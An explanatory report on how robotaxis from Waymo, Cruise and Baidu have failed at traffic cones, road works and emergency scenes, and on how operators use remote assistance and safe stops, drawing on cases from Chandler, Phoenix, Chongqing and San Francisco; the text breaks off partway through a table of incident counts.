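# How robotaxis fail at traffic cones and unusual road scenes, and how operators use remote assistance and minimal-risk manoeuvres

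## How a robotaxi drives, asks for help and stops

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software, with nobody at the wheel. Passengers order one through an app, and it travels on ordinary public roads. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Its vehicles had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Robotaxis handle ordinary traffic relatively well, but they do worse where something temporary overrides the usual layout of the road, such as a row of traffic cones, a closed freeway ramp, or a police officer waving cars through a junction whose lights have failed. Since 2021, some robotaxis have driven into lanes that road crews had closed, and others have stopped in traffic and stayed there until a person came to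 move them.

When the software cannot interpret a scene, it can either request advice from a person in a remote office or stop the car. Either response may resolve the problem in seconds or make it worse.

### From sensors to steering

The hardware and software that drive a robotaxi are called an automated driving system, or ADS. The term comes from SAE International, an engineering association whose standard J3016 supplies most of the field's vocabulary. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines an ADS as a system that can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task includes everything a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination or when to set off.

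Engineers usually describe an ADS as a chain of steps. Its inputs are a detailed stored map of lanes, kerbs, signals and speed limits, and data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception turns the sensor data into a list of nearby objects, such as cyclists, parked vans and cones, with a position and speed for each. Prediction estimates what each object will do over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning then picks a path and speed for the car that make progress, follow the traffic rules and stay clear of the other objects' likely paths. The last step converts the plan into steering and braking, and the whole chain repeats many times a second.

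A robotaxi may detect every cone in a row and still go wrong, because it has to recognise from their arrangement that the lane is closed, while its map still shows the lane as open. A planner that treats the cones as separate obstacles can find a gap between two of them wide enough for the car and steer through it into the closed lane. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, who told a local television station in November 2026 that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the roadway, but "many times, it can't understand context".

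The chain is a simplification, and for some systems a large one. Tesla uses an "end-to-end neural network" trained on video of human driving, Reuters reported in *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, published in The Straits Times. In such a design, a single trained network does most of the processing that turns camera images into driving commands, so an engineer cannot trace a failure to a separate perception module. The links still help an outside observer describe a failure, by asking whether the car behaved as if it had not detected the cones or as if it had detected them but misinterpreted them.

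### Level 4 and the operational design domain

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a typical human could drive). At Level 2, a person must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving, but a person may have to take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, which robotaxi services aim for, the ADS drives and handles any problems without relying on a person to step in, but only under stated conditions.

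Manufacturers assign the automation level themselves, based on what they designed the system to do, and SAE International accepts that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. The level is therefore limited evidence of how well a car drives, and a Level 4 car that enters a work zone by mistake is still classed as Level 4.

The stated conditions make up the operational design domain, or ODD. It can cover geography, weather, time of day, speed, types of road, and whether features such as lane markings are present. SAE International gives the example of a system for freeways only, in slow traffic and fair weather, on roads with good markings and no construction. A company can therefore exclude road works from the domain, but road works appear overnight and conditions change in the middle of a trip. Under the standard, the ADS determines when a change is serious enough to call for a fallback,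 so an ADS that fails to recognise a work zone will also fail to recognise that it has left its domain.

Companies and regulators often redraw the domain. For example, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, Waymo allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas until November 2026. It then withdrew from freeways in all five but kept running on surface streets.

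### Help from a distance

SAE International defines remote assistance as a human elsewhere giving a driverless vehicle information or advice when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The assistance is "event-driven", meaning that something has to prompt it, and the ADS still performs the complete driving task while the human helps. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best-practice document (AVSC, 2023) calls the prompting conditions "triggers" and describes the help as guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control of the vehicle. Operators use remote assistance partly to save money, because it spares them the cost and delay of sending someone out to free a stuck car (AutoVision News, *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*).

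In remote driving, by contrast, a distant human steers, brakes or accelerates in real time over a network link, and can overrule the ADS. Many people call this "teleoperation", a word that SAE International avoids because writers use it to mean too many things.

J3016 has no separate entry for remote monitoring. A standard for low-speed driverless vehicles on fixed routes from BSI, the British standards body, lists monitoring, assistance and driving as three functions of remote support. Monitoring here means watching a vehicle so that someone can help it when necessary. The boundary between monitoring and driving is debatable. BSI (2023), a vocabulary of automated-driving terms, counts any monitoring of the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" as remote driving, even if the person never touches a control. An earlier edition was closer to SAE International's wording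 and did not make this explicit.

The difference between advising and driving also matters for assigning blame. A remote assistant may give the ADS a new path or a revised goal, which the ADS then follows. If the advice is wrong, the car can do something dangerous even though no human steered it. Staffing and network delay also matter, and companies gave the US Senate details about both in 2026.

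### What counts as a safe stop

When a trip cannot or should not continue, a Level 4 system must bring the car to a minimal-risk condition, which SAE International's J3016 defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The driving that leads there is commonly called a minimal-risk manoeuvre, though J3016 does not define that phrase and uses the term "fallback". The car may simply stop in its current path, or it may drive further to leave the traffic lane or even return to its depot. The trade-offs between these options became clear in San Francisco in 2022 and 2023.

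J3016 is ambiguous about whether a car stopped in a live traffic lane is in a minimal-risk condition, according to an essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022). If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard suddenly makes a narrow road impassable, stopping in the lane is the best that any driver, human or automated, could do. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors that the ADS needs to check its path to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best that this ADS can do, even though the car still runs and the shoulder is still there. The essay therefore distinguishes the "attainable" minimal-risk condition, which is whatever state the ADS can reach given its own limits, from the "expected" one, which is the state it should reach given the vehicle and the road, regardless of those limits. After the deer collision, the ADS reaches the attainable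 condition but not the expected one, and the essay describes this as a failure, though perhaps a forgivable one.

The essay argues for the proposal on logical grounds. If any stop a system manages counts as a minimal-risk condition, every system that can stop always achieves one, and the promise that separates Level 4 from Level 3 becomes empty. The essay concedes that someone has to decide where the ADS ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, and that a brake actuator could belong to either. The distinction still gives a fairly clear answer for cones. If a robotaxi halts in an open lane because its software cannot interpret a work zone, the vehicle has no mechanical fault and the human drivers behind it can see the way through. By the essay's test, that stop is a failure of the ADS, even where J3016's wording would accept it.

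### A blocked lane

In a simplified example, a robotaxi is travelling in the right-hand lane of a two-lane, one-way street. Ahead, cones and a utility truck close that lane. The perception system detects the cones and the truck, the prediction system predicts that the truck will stay put, and the planning system finds a legal route in the left lane. The car signals, waits for a gap, merges and carries on without contacting anyone.

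If the street instead has one lane in each direction, the only way past the truck is across the centre line into oncoming traffic, which the rules normally forbid. The planner finds no path that it rates as acceptable, so the car stops short of the cones and sends a request for help with its camera images. A remote assistant sees that the road crew has left room and marks a path around the works. The ADS drives that path itself, still checking for oncoming cars. SAE International uses almost this case to illustrate remote assistance. In its other example, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and the assistant recognises it as an empty bag and tells the ADS to proceed.

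If no answer comes, the connection drops, or the remote assistant cannot tell what the crew wants either, the car stops. It pulls over if it can find a place. Otherwise it stays where it is with its hazard lights on, and an employee may have to come and drive it away. A car that waits in the lane for advice is already blocking the lane, so asking for help and stopping overlap a good deal in practice.

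All of this depends on the software detecting its own uncertainty. If the planner rates a gap between two cones as a good path, the car doesn't request help, and no human learns of the problem until afterwards. Adding more remote assistants would not prevent this.

### Rare scenes and large fleets

Engineers call an unusual situation of this kind an edge case. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes edge cases as situations that the vehicles "have no script to handle". Each one is rare, but a large fleet meets them often. Suppose a car meets a particular scene once in 100,000 miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year will meet it about once a decade, while a fleet that drives a million miles a week will meet it about ten times a week. There are also many kinds of rare scene. With a hundred of them, each equally rare, the same fleet would meet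 about a thousand such scenes a week.

The real mileage is larger than in the example. El Español puts Waymo's growth at about 50 million miles a quarter, or close to four million a week. At the same invented rate, a single kind of scene would turn up nearly 40 times a week, or five to six times a day. Empty cars add to the exposure. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found from state data that Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger.

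The arithmetic assumes that each encounter is independent, but on real roads encounters cluster. A work zone may stay in place for weeks, and every robotaxi on that route will encounter it. The cars also run the same software, so if one misreads the cones, the next may well misread them in the same way.

### Who runs the services in late 2026

Waymo does not publish its exact fleet size (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). The best recent figure is roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, which Stumpf takes from a report by the news site Semafor based on unnamed sources (*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The same sources say Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. If each car drove as far as it does now and the software stayed the same, a fivefold fleet would meet five times as many edge cases. Herger counted 13 metropolitan areas with Waymo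 service at the start of September, and Potter gave 15 in November (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*); part of the difference may come from how the boundaries are drawn. In September, the service was completing more than half a million paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*).

Tesla is growing quickly from a smaller base. On 11 November 2026, the Texas state register of automated vehicles listed 1,302 Tesla robotaxis and 1,297 from Waymo, as Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) reported. Tesla had listed 739 a month earlier. But a company may register a car long before it carries anyone, and the register does not record whether a safety employee rides along.

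The largest operator in China is Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a summary of Baidu's third-quarter results, reports that Apollo Go was in 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) of automated driving in the quarter. That is under half of Waymo's quarterly distance, and it may include cars with a safety driver. Apollo Go's rival Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September, according to Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year. This report has no equally recent fleet figures for two other operators: WeRide, another Chinese rival, and Zoox, an Amazon company whose purpose-built vehicle has no steering wheel.

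### Who regulates them

Three agencies matter most for the California cases. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls nationwide. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or deploy driverless vehicles on the state's public roads, and it can narrow that permission. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported. The order applied only in California, and Waymo itself decided to withdraw from freeways in other states. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates the taxi business by granting permission to carry passengers and charge them. It also collects trip data, which is the source of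 Hubbard's count of 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026.

In a software recall, the company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and fixes it with new software or limits on where the cars may drive. The cars usually stay in service. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 over their behaviour around school buses, and nearly 3,900 in June 2026 after some had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News. The second figure is close to Waymo's whole fleet because the recall covered the cars that ran the defective software, though only a small number of them had ever driven into a work zone.

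## Chandler, Arizona, 2021: a driverless van and a row of cones

In the spring of 2021, Waymo offered driverless rides to the public only in the suburbs east of Phoenix, Arizona. Joel Johnson, a college student and frequent customer, filmed his rides and posted them on YouTube as JJRicks. His 54th video shows a Waymo van in Chandler stopping at a coned-off lane, then moving off and stopping again several times while the company's staff tried to reach it.

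Johnson said the video was uncut until a human took over the driving. On his website, JJRicks (2021), he wrote that Waymo had asked to preview the video but had no right to edit it. The exact date is uncertain. Oitzman's *Passenger of confused Waymo robotaxi discusses what went wrong* gives 3 May, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 347* gives 6 May.

### The ride

Johnson was on his way back from a supermarket, he says in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo taxi gets stuck in Chandler traffic, runs from support crew*. The trouble starts about twelve and a half minutes into the video, according to Autoblog (2021). The van reached a stop sign where it was due to turn right onto a four-lane road, but workers had coned off the nearest lane, which a right-turning car would normally enter. The passenger screen still showed a planned path into that lane, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo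 Self-Driving Taxi Goes Rogue, Blocking Traffic & Evading Capture* (2021). The van stayed where it was, and Johnson called the support line.

The support agent told him that a roadside worker in a yellow vest was coming, and asked him to keep his seat belt on in case the van started moving. The van moved before anyone arrived. It completed the turn, then stopped between the two lanes, blocking part of the open one. After four minutes, it reversed slightly and blocked more of the lane. Drivers honked and crossed the double yellow line to get past, according to a CNN Business report that ABC 17 News ran as *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*.

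By then the road works were ending. A crew came to collect the cones, removed one from the van's path, and asked Johnson whether anybody could move the vehicle. The van stayed put for a few more minutes, although the road ahead was clear. Then it pulled away while the agent was still explaining that help was coming, and she asked whether they were moving.

Further down the road, the van reached more cones and stopped again. A roadside vehicle caught up with it, and Johnson warned the agent, "You better hurry up, it's going to escape." As the worker approached, the van drove off again for a short distance. A remote signal then immobilised it and unlocked the doors. The worker got in and drove Johnson to his destination. He arrived about 20 minutes late, and Waymo refunded the fare.

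Accounts differ on how close the rescuers were when the van first drove away. The BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help* reports that roadside assistance arrived just as the van left its position in the blocked lane, whereas CNN Business reports that it arrived further down the road. The robotics writer Brad Templeton, who analysed the video for Forbes, counted three sudden restarts, two of them just as the rescue driver arrived. When a reader objected that no rescuer was visible the first time, Templeton replied that Johnson could be heard pointing out the rescue car as it passed in the opposite direction.

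Waymo's dispatch process made the wait longer. Templeton (2021), in *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation*, points out that Waymo cancelled the rescue whenever the van moved, even a short distance, and had to start again at the next stop. At one point the agent found that no crew was on its way, because the van no longer counted as stranded. She also told Johnson that the crews covered an area, usually from two to five miles away, and did not follow individual cars.

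### The wrong guidance

Waymo told Johnson, in a statement he included in the video, that the van "detected an unusual situation" in an extended work zone and requested the attention of a remote specialist in its Fleet Response team. According to the statement, the team then "provided incorrect guidance", which made it hard for the van to resume its route. CNN Business learned that the guidance concerned the van's trajectory and that Waymo considered it "improper", but the company declined to elaborate.

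It is still unknown what instructions the remote worker sent the van, and the explanations here are conjecture from the video. As Johnson understood it, Waymo's remote staff could set a point on the map for the van to reach, or tell it to ignore an obstacle. Templeton wondered whether someone had told the software that the cones were not there, or that the road had only one lane. Such an instruction would conflict with what the sensors detected at every later row of cones, which might explain why the van kept stopping after it had left the original junction. The mistake may also have come earlier, since the van took an odd detour before it reached the stop sign.

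On Waymo's account, the software correctly detected that it could not handle the scene and requested help. But in its statement Waymo focused on the human error that followed and said little about why the van needed help. A closed right-hand lane is a common sight, and Templeton was surprised that Waymo had not tested many versions of it in simulation. He expected occasional mistakes with cones and occasional bad advice, but he was more critical of Waymo for having no orderly way to recover from them.

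He also disputed Waymo's claim that the van "operated the vehicle safely" until help came. The van had forced other drivers into the oncoming lane or the work zone, and the rescue driver had to walk into traffic to reach the door. The van's halts in the open lane also count as failures of its automated driving system under the Stanford essay's test. Templeton would have preferred the van to wait inside the coned-off area, once a person had confirmed it was safe to enter.

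Bryant Walker Smith, who studies automated vehicles at the University of South Carolina, told CNN Business he was surprised that nobody ordered the van to stay put so that the roadside crew could take over. Templeton agreed that Waymo should have done this, and recommended sending a crew at the first sign of a stall and recalling it only once the problem was definitely over. He also thought Waymo should have made use of Johnson, who could see that the lane was closed and was on the phone to the company throughout. He suggested that a licensed passenger might drive the car out as a last resort, though this raises obvious liability problems. Waymo said it had "improved our operational process" but did not say how.

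Johnson kept riding. He had taken 146 trips by then, and he told CNN Business that it would be "disingenuous to write them off because of one incident".

### From a cone to a closed lane

CNN Business attributed the failure partly to the van's reliance on detailed maps. Templeton disagreed, arguing that the map showed the shape of the road correctly and that the van had detected and located the cones accurately but did not interpret them correctly. The two explanations overlap, because the map also recorded the lane as open.

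Software has to complete four steps to recognise and respond to a closed lane, and it can fail at any of them. It must detect the cones, group them into a line, decide which side of the line is closed, and then override the map and the lane markings.

Detecting cones is the easiest part of handling them, but software can still miss one that is lying on its side, hidden behind a parked van or too far away to show up clearly. It can also correctly detect cones that aren't marking anything, such as a stack on the back of a maintenance truck. A system that doesn't check whether cones are standing on the road may mistake a truck carrying them at 30 mph for a lane closure and brake.

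Grouping makes small detection errors matter more. If cones stand 10 metres apart and the software joins any two cones up to 15 metres apart into one line, missing a single cone leaves a 20-metre gap, which splits the line in two and looks like an opening. If the software detects each cone with 95% probability, independently of the others, the chance that it detects every cone in a row of 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. Real systems process many frames a second, which corrects random misses, but they may miss a fallen cone in every frame for the same reason. Crews also leave real gaps, for example at driveways and for their own trucks, and a driver has to recognise that the closure continues on the far side.

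The hard part in Chandler was probably telling which lane was closed. Templeton noted that the cones made this clear only at the junctions. Between junctions, a driver saw two lanes with an occasional cone on the line dividing them, which looks the same whichever lane is closed. People work it out by remembering how the cones stood at the last junction, or by watching which lane other cars use. Templeton suspected that the van did neither, since developers of automated vehicles tend to focus on the present scene and the last few seconds. A remote worker who joins at the second stop hasn't seen the cones at the last junction either, unless they rewind the video.

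Waymo (2024) uses a very similar case to explain how its remote staff help. A car that comes to a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones may contact an agent to confirm which lane the cones are meant to close. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of such situations without help. The company therefore considers it reasonable to ask a human which side of the cones is closed, although a human made a mistake in Chandler.

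A driverless car needs enough evidence of a closure before it overrides its map. Suppose road crews have closed one stretch of lane in every thousand. A certain pattern of cones appears at 90% of the closed stretches, and also at 0.5% of the open ones, where somebody has dropped cones or left them by the kerb. A million stretches would then include 900 closed ones with the pattern and 4,995 open ones with it, so a car that detects the pattern should put the chance of a closure at only about 15%. If it also detects a lit arrow board, and such boards are 20 times as likely at closed stretches with the pattern as at open ones with it, the chance rises to about 78%.

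These figures are invented, and a trained network may never calculate anything so explicit, but the trade-off is real. Software that treats a few cones as a lane closure will also stop for stray cones and block traffic, but requiring more evidence means it will sometimes drive into a closed lane. Old lane markings make the problem worse, because when a crew shifts the lanes sideways, the original paint often remains visible and matches the map.

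A robotaxi also has to recognise when a closure ends. When the Chandler crew picked up its cones, the closure ended within minutes, but the van stayed where it was. Templeton thought it might have been waiting for a human to confirm that the works were over.

### What researchers have measured

*ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024), from Carnegie Mellon University, provides the most detailed public evidence on how well software interprets work zones. It contains 7,416 images of more than 5,000 work zones in 18 US cities. The researchers took about a third of the images with an iPhone while driving around Pittsburgh and found the rest in an existing collection of road videos. They labelled 15 types of object, including cones, drums, barriers, arrow boards, workers and police officers, and transcribed the signs.

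Ghosh and colleagues were motivated partly by the shortage of work zones in older driving datasets, which gave models trained on them little opportunity to learn about such scenes. nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, has only 19 sequences with work zones. When the researchers searched two other large collections, they found fewer than 1,000 work-zone images, or 0.4% of one collection and 2.3% of the other.

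The researchers first tested two general-purpose detectors, which look for any object a user names. They scored 2.9 and 4.2 on average precision (AP), a scale from 0 to 100 that rises as a model finds more of the objects, raises fewer false alarms and outlines each object more exactly. Mask R-CNN, an older design, scored 29.9 after training on ROADWork, so much of the weakness came from missing training data. Its score was 43.8 for objects that looked large in the image but only 16 for small ones, which on a road tend to be distant. A car needs to detect distant cones to change lanes in good time. The scores are averages across all 15 types of object, and a score of 30 does not mean that the model missed 70% of the cones.

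Ghosh and colleagues also had to define a work zone, since cones can appear elsewhere, such as in a car park. They defined it as activity on the road, marked out by particular objects and people, that changes the road network and therefore the traffic rules. To search for new examples automatically, they used a cruder test, which an image passed if it held at least three work-zone objects, of at least two types, covering at least 10% of the picture. With this rule, the trained detector found 411 work-zone images in one of the older collections, and 85% of its choices were right. A general detector using the same rule found 32 and was right about half the time. The rule suits archive searches but would be a poor guide for a car, because a row of cones with no sign, truck or worker in view contains only one type of object and would fail the test. Stretches of the Chandler road may have looked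 much like that.

Signs were also hard to read. The images contain 360 different sign texts and 62 kinds of symbol, many of them rare. A standard text-reading model got 56% of the words right overall and 13% on small signs. Enlarging the image around each sign raised the figure for small signs to about a third. Even a correctly read sign may soon change. In one sequence, a worker holds up "STOP" and then turns the sign round to "SLOW" after a truck has passed.

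The remaining tests were closer to driving. General image-captioning models described work zones vaguely or falsely. Training on ROADWork improved the descriptions a good deal, but they still included objects that were not in the scene, though fewer when a separate detector gave the model a list of what was there. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a model to predict from an image the route a human driver had taken. In 53.6% of cases, the predicted end point was within half a degree of the true direction. Half a degree is about 44 centimetres at 50 metres, which is accurate enough to pick the right lane. Larger errors are harder to interpret, because a path that differs from the human driver's may still be safe.

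The comparison between cities may matter most for companies that are expanding, such as Waymo, which has gone from one metropolitan area in 2021 to more than a dozen in 2026. Barriers, panels and police cars look different from place to place. Ghosh and colleagues trained a detector on labelled images from one city, then adapted it to the other cities without labels, using the best methods they could find. On a more lenient version of AP, the adapted detector scored 5.4 points lower for cones and 20.7 points lower for vertical panels than a detector trained with labels from every city.

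The dataset is a limited guide to robotaxis. Nearly all the pictures show daylight and fair weather, and they come from phone cameras, whereas a Waymo also carries lidar and radar, and its software is trained on the company's own recordings. The general models date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones would probably do better. *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2026), from a federally funded German project, cites ROADWork and continues the academic work. Operators, however, do not publish how often their cars miss a cone or misjudge a closure. Waymo's June recall over ramp closures and construction zones is the nearest thing to an official sign of the problem in 2026. It confirms that such failures still occur but does not show how often.

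### Phoenix, June 2024: the oncoming lane

Three years after the Chandler ride, a Waymo in neighbouring Phoenix ended up on the wrong side of the road beside some road works. McKay's *Phoenix Police Pull Over Waymo Vehicle for Wrong-Way Driving* dates the incident to 19 June 2024 and places it near Seventh Avenue and Osborn Road. A police officer stopped the car just after 11 am. His body camera recorded him greeting the empty driver's seat, and the car then connected him to a support agent (The Independent, *Nobody's home*).

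The officer told a passer-by that the car "was going eastbound in the westbound lanes". He said that when he switched on his lights, "it takes off in the intersection", a remark Jalopnik's *Self-Driving Taxi Drives Into Oncoming Traffic, Takes Off From Cop* quotes from a local television report. Police1 reported that, according to police dispatch records, the car also ran a red light and "freaked out".

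Waymo said that "inconsistent construction signage" led the car into the wrong lane, and that something then blocked it from returning for about 30 seconds. At a constant 25 mph, it would have covered roughly 335 metres against the traffic in that time. The company did not claim that the sensors had failed, and its account fits the car mistaking an oncoming lane for one it could use. The signs may well have been confusing, but contradictory signs are common at road works, and a driver who is unsure which side to take can slow down or stop before entering either.

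In its explanation, Waymo did not say which signs contradicted each other, whether human drivers made the same mistake that morning, or whether the car requested remote help before it crossed over. The company has not released the car's own recording. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether the car drove through the junction to find a safe place to stop, as a driver might with a police car behind, or made a further error. The Chandler van did stop and request advice before it turned.

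### Chongqing, August 2025: the pit

The case with the greatest potential for injury has the least public information. In early August 2025, a Baidu Apollo Go robotaxi carrying a woman fell into a construction pit in the Yongchuan district of Chongqing, in south-western China. The pit was three metres deep, according to The Standard's *Baidu self driving taxi falls into 3m pit in Chongqing*. Bystanders lowered a wooden ladder, and she climbed out unhurt. The Standard dates the fall to 6 August, while a social-media post by the newspaper Shanghai Daily gives 7 August.

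Witnesses said that workers had dug up the road for municipal works and fenced off the hole with barricades and warning signs. A local shop owner gave a Chinese newspaper a similar account. TimesLIVE's *Baidu robotaxi falls into construction pit in China* (2025) reported that Reuters had verified where bystanders had filmed their videos but could not establish how the car reached the pit. It is unclear whether the car hit the barrier on its way in.

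The barrier matters because a hole is hard for roof-mounted sensors to detect. For a sensor two metres above the road, a pit three metres across whose near edge is 30 metres ahead takes up only about a third of a degree of the vertical view. A barrier one metre tall at the same distance takes up nearly two degrees. It also reflects laser pulses and radar directly, while a pit mostly shows up as missing road surface. An automated car therefore depends heavily on whatever workers have put around a hole, and on treating it as a closed boundary.

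Several explanations fit what is known. The software may have missed the barriers, or detected them and planned a path through a gap. Somebody may have moved one before the car came. A braking fault, an error in the car's estimate of its position, or bad advice from a remote worker could have had the same result. The witnesses' statements make it less likely that the site had no protection, but they do not show how the barriers were arranged when the car arrived.

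Baidu did not immediately answer Reuters' questions and has not published a technical account of how its car got past a fence and fell. It said that safety was its "top priority" and that its fleet had covered more than 100 million kilometres without a "liability accident". That claim depends on how the company assigns liability.

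## San Francisco, 2022 to 2023: driverless cars stopped in traffic

Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, won permission in June 2022 to charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco, and Waymo increased its driverless operations in the city in early 2023. City staff recorded almost 600 incidents within about a year, which gave the public its first large record of robotaxis stopping in traffic.

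### Many cars at once

On the evening of 18 May 2022, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. The cars sat in the street, and staff could not see where they were or talk to the passengers inside, according to internal documents obtained by WIRED and quoted in Jalopnik's *Cruise Server Crash Causes Self-Driving Car Blockades On San Francisco Streets*.

On 28 June, nearly 60 cars again stopped across the city over a 90-minute period after losing touch with a Cruise server, according to SFist (2022), citing WIRED. The most visible cluster formed at Gough and Fulton streets, where an eyewitness told the San Francisco Examiner that as many as 20 cars stood still for about two hours (*Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night*, 2022). Cruise said only that an "issue" had caused some of its vehicles to cluster. According to a Reddit post cited by The Drive,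 the first employee arrived after about 20 minutes and set out warning triangles, and six or seven people eventually drove the cars away. With so few people for up to 20 cars, some cars had to wait while staff moved others.

According to Data Center Dynamics, an anonymous Cruise employee wrote to the California Public Utilities Commission that the company lost contact with its cars "with regularity". An anonymous letter is weak evidence by itself, but two outages within six weeks are consistent with the claim.

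On 11 August 2023, ten Cruise cars stopped in the narrow streets of North Beach. Cruise first blamed limited phone bandwidth caused by a music festival more than four miles away, then said that a pedestrian had interfered with the cars. In *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the City and County of San Francisco described both explanations and found neither reassuring. Cruise had told NHTSA that its planned purpose-built vehicle would carry SIM cards from all three major phone networks and could keep driving for a time without a connection, unless it needed remote help. The city reasoned that if limited bandwidth did stop the cars, either some of them had needed remote help at that moment or the safeguards had failed.

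By September 2023, the city had received more than 40 reports of incidents involving several Cruise cars at once, over half of them in August. In SFCTA's *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023), a presentation to the county transportation authority, officials warned that a power cut, a phone outage or a software failure could stop many cars during a disaster. A power cut stopped many Waymo cars in December 2025.

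### Tape, wires, concrete and cones

On the night of 21 March 2023, after a severe storm, two Cruise cars drove through yellow caution tape near Leavenworth and Clay streets. One of them caught a low-hanging city bus wire and dragged it along the rest of the block. The San Francisco Chronicle, quoted in Slashdot's *Driverless Taxis are Causing More 'Disruptions', San Francisco Officials Complain*, reported that the cars stopped only after driving through a second set of tape and some sandwich boards. Cruise staff had to back the entangled car up half a block to release the tension.

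The danger was limited because the transit agency had already cut power to the lines and both cars happened to be empty, as CleanTechnica's *5 Weird Places Robotaxis Are Driving In San Francisco* (2023) notes. Cruise told ABC7 News that some of its cars had "briefly entered areas with downed trees or power lines". It said some had driven out by themselves and it had sent teams to remove the others. Before dawn the next morning, a few blocks along Clay Street, another Cruise car entered a construction zone that a crew had coned off. Two months later, a Cruise car drove through police tape into a crime scene.

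Caution tape poses much the same problem as a row of cones. It is there to keep cars away from what lies behind it, but hitting the tape itself would hardly damage a car. Software that judges obstacles by the harm a collision would cause may therefore not stop for it.

In mid-August 2023, a Cruise car entered a paving site on Golden Gate Avenue and drove a short distance into fresh concrete before its front wheels sank (Mihalascu, 2023, *Cruise AV Robotaxi Gets Stuck In Wet Concrete In San Francisco*). It had no passengers, according to Tangermann's *Spinning Wheels*. Wet concrete is flat and can look like a finished road, so a car has to rely largely on whatever the crew has placed around the concrete, as with the pit in Chongqing. Remote assistance could not help once the wheels had sunk.

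In July 2023, activists from Safe Street Rebel, a group opposed to the expansion of robotaxi service, deliberately stopped Cruise and Waymo cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, and encouraged others to do the same. A car typically stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone. Waymo called the practice vandalism. Stopping is a defensible response to an unexplained object on the bonnet, but a remote assistant who can see the cone cannot remove it.

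### In the way of fire crews

The fire department's complaints were the most serious. On 23 January 2023, a Cruise car drove into a fire scene, and a firefighter could stop it only by banging on the bonnet and smashing a window. In another case (Kerr, 2023), a Waymo car crept towards a hose that firefighters had just filled with water. Police managed to put the car in park and waited for Waymo to collect it.

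A car can do harm by driving over a fire hose, whether the hose is empty or full. If an empty hose catches on the wheel and axle, the car can drag it along and may sweep nearby firefighters off their feet. A full hose can burst, cutting off water to the fire. During a drill, a Cruise car badly damaged two fittings that let crews run several smaller hoses from one supply.

Cars also blocked fire stations and routes to emergencies. Firefighters can shout or wave to tell a human driver to move, but to get a driverless car moved they had to phone Cruise or Waymo or talk to a remote worker through the car window. Most firefighters do not carry phones on emergency calls. Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson said some cars had stayed at a scene for 30 minutes while staff at the control centre made suggestions. Police and parking officers who direct traffic had the same trouble, since they cannot safely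 leave a junction to discuss one vehicle.

Errors by remote advisers made some of these incidents worse. Both Cruise and Waymo cited such errors when the city reviewed a sample of incidents with them, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), slides for a state hearing on 7 August. Waymo therefore had more errors of this kind after the one in Chandler, although the slides give no number.

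The companies cited their outreach to first responders, and Waymo said it had trained 2,500 of them, including more than 900 from San Francisco's police and fire departments. City officials replied that the training did not address the current problems. They wanted cars that recognised tape, cones and wires, left emergency scenes faster, and obeyed people directing traffic. They also wanted firefighters to be able to move the cars themselves. By October, the city was sending the companies electronic notices of active fires that specified how far away the cars should stay, and both companies reported software improvements. Officials said it was too early to tell whether these worked.

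One well-known complaint remained in dispute. In a video taken after a mass shooting in the Mission District in June 2023, someone shouts that a Cruise car is blocking the emergency services. Cruise insisted that its car had handled the scene properly (SFist, 2023).

### What the counts measured

Several counts circulated in 2023, and the differences between them are easy to miss.

| Count | Who recorded it | What qualified | Period |
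|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | Callers to 911 | Unplanned stops | 29 May to 31 December 2022 |
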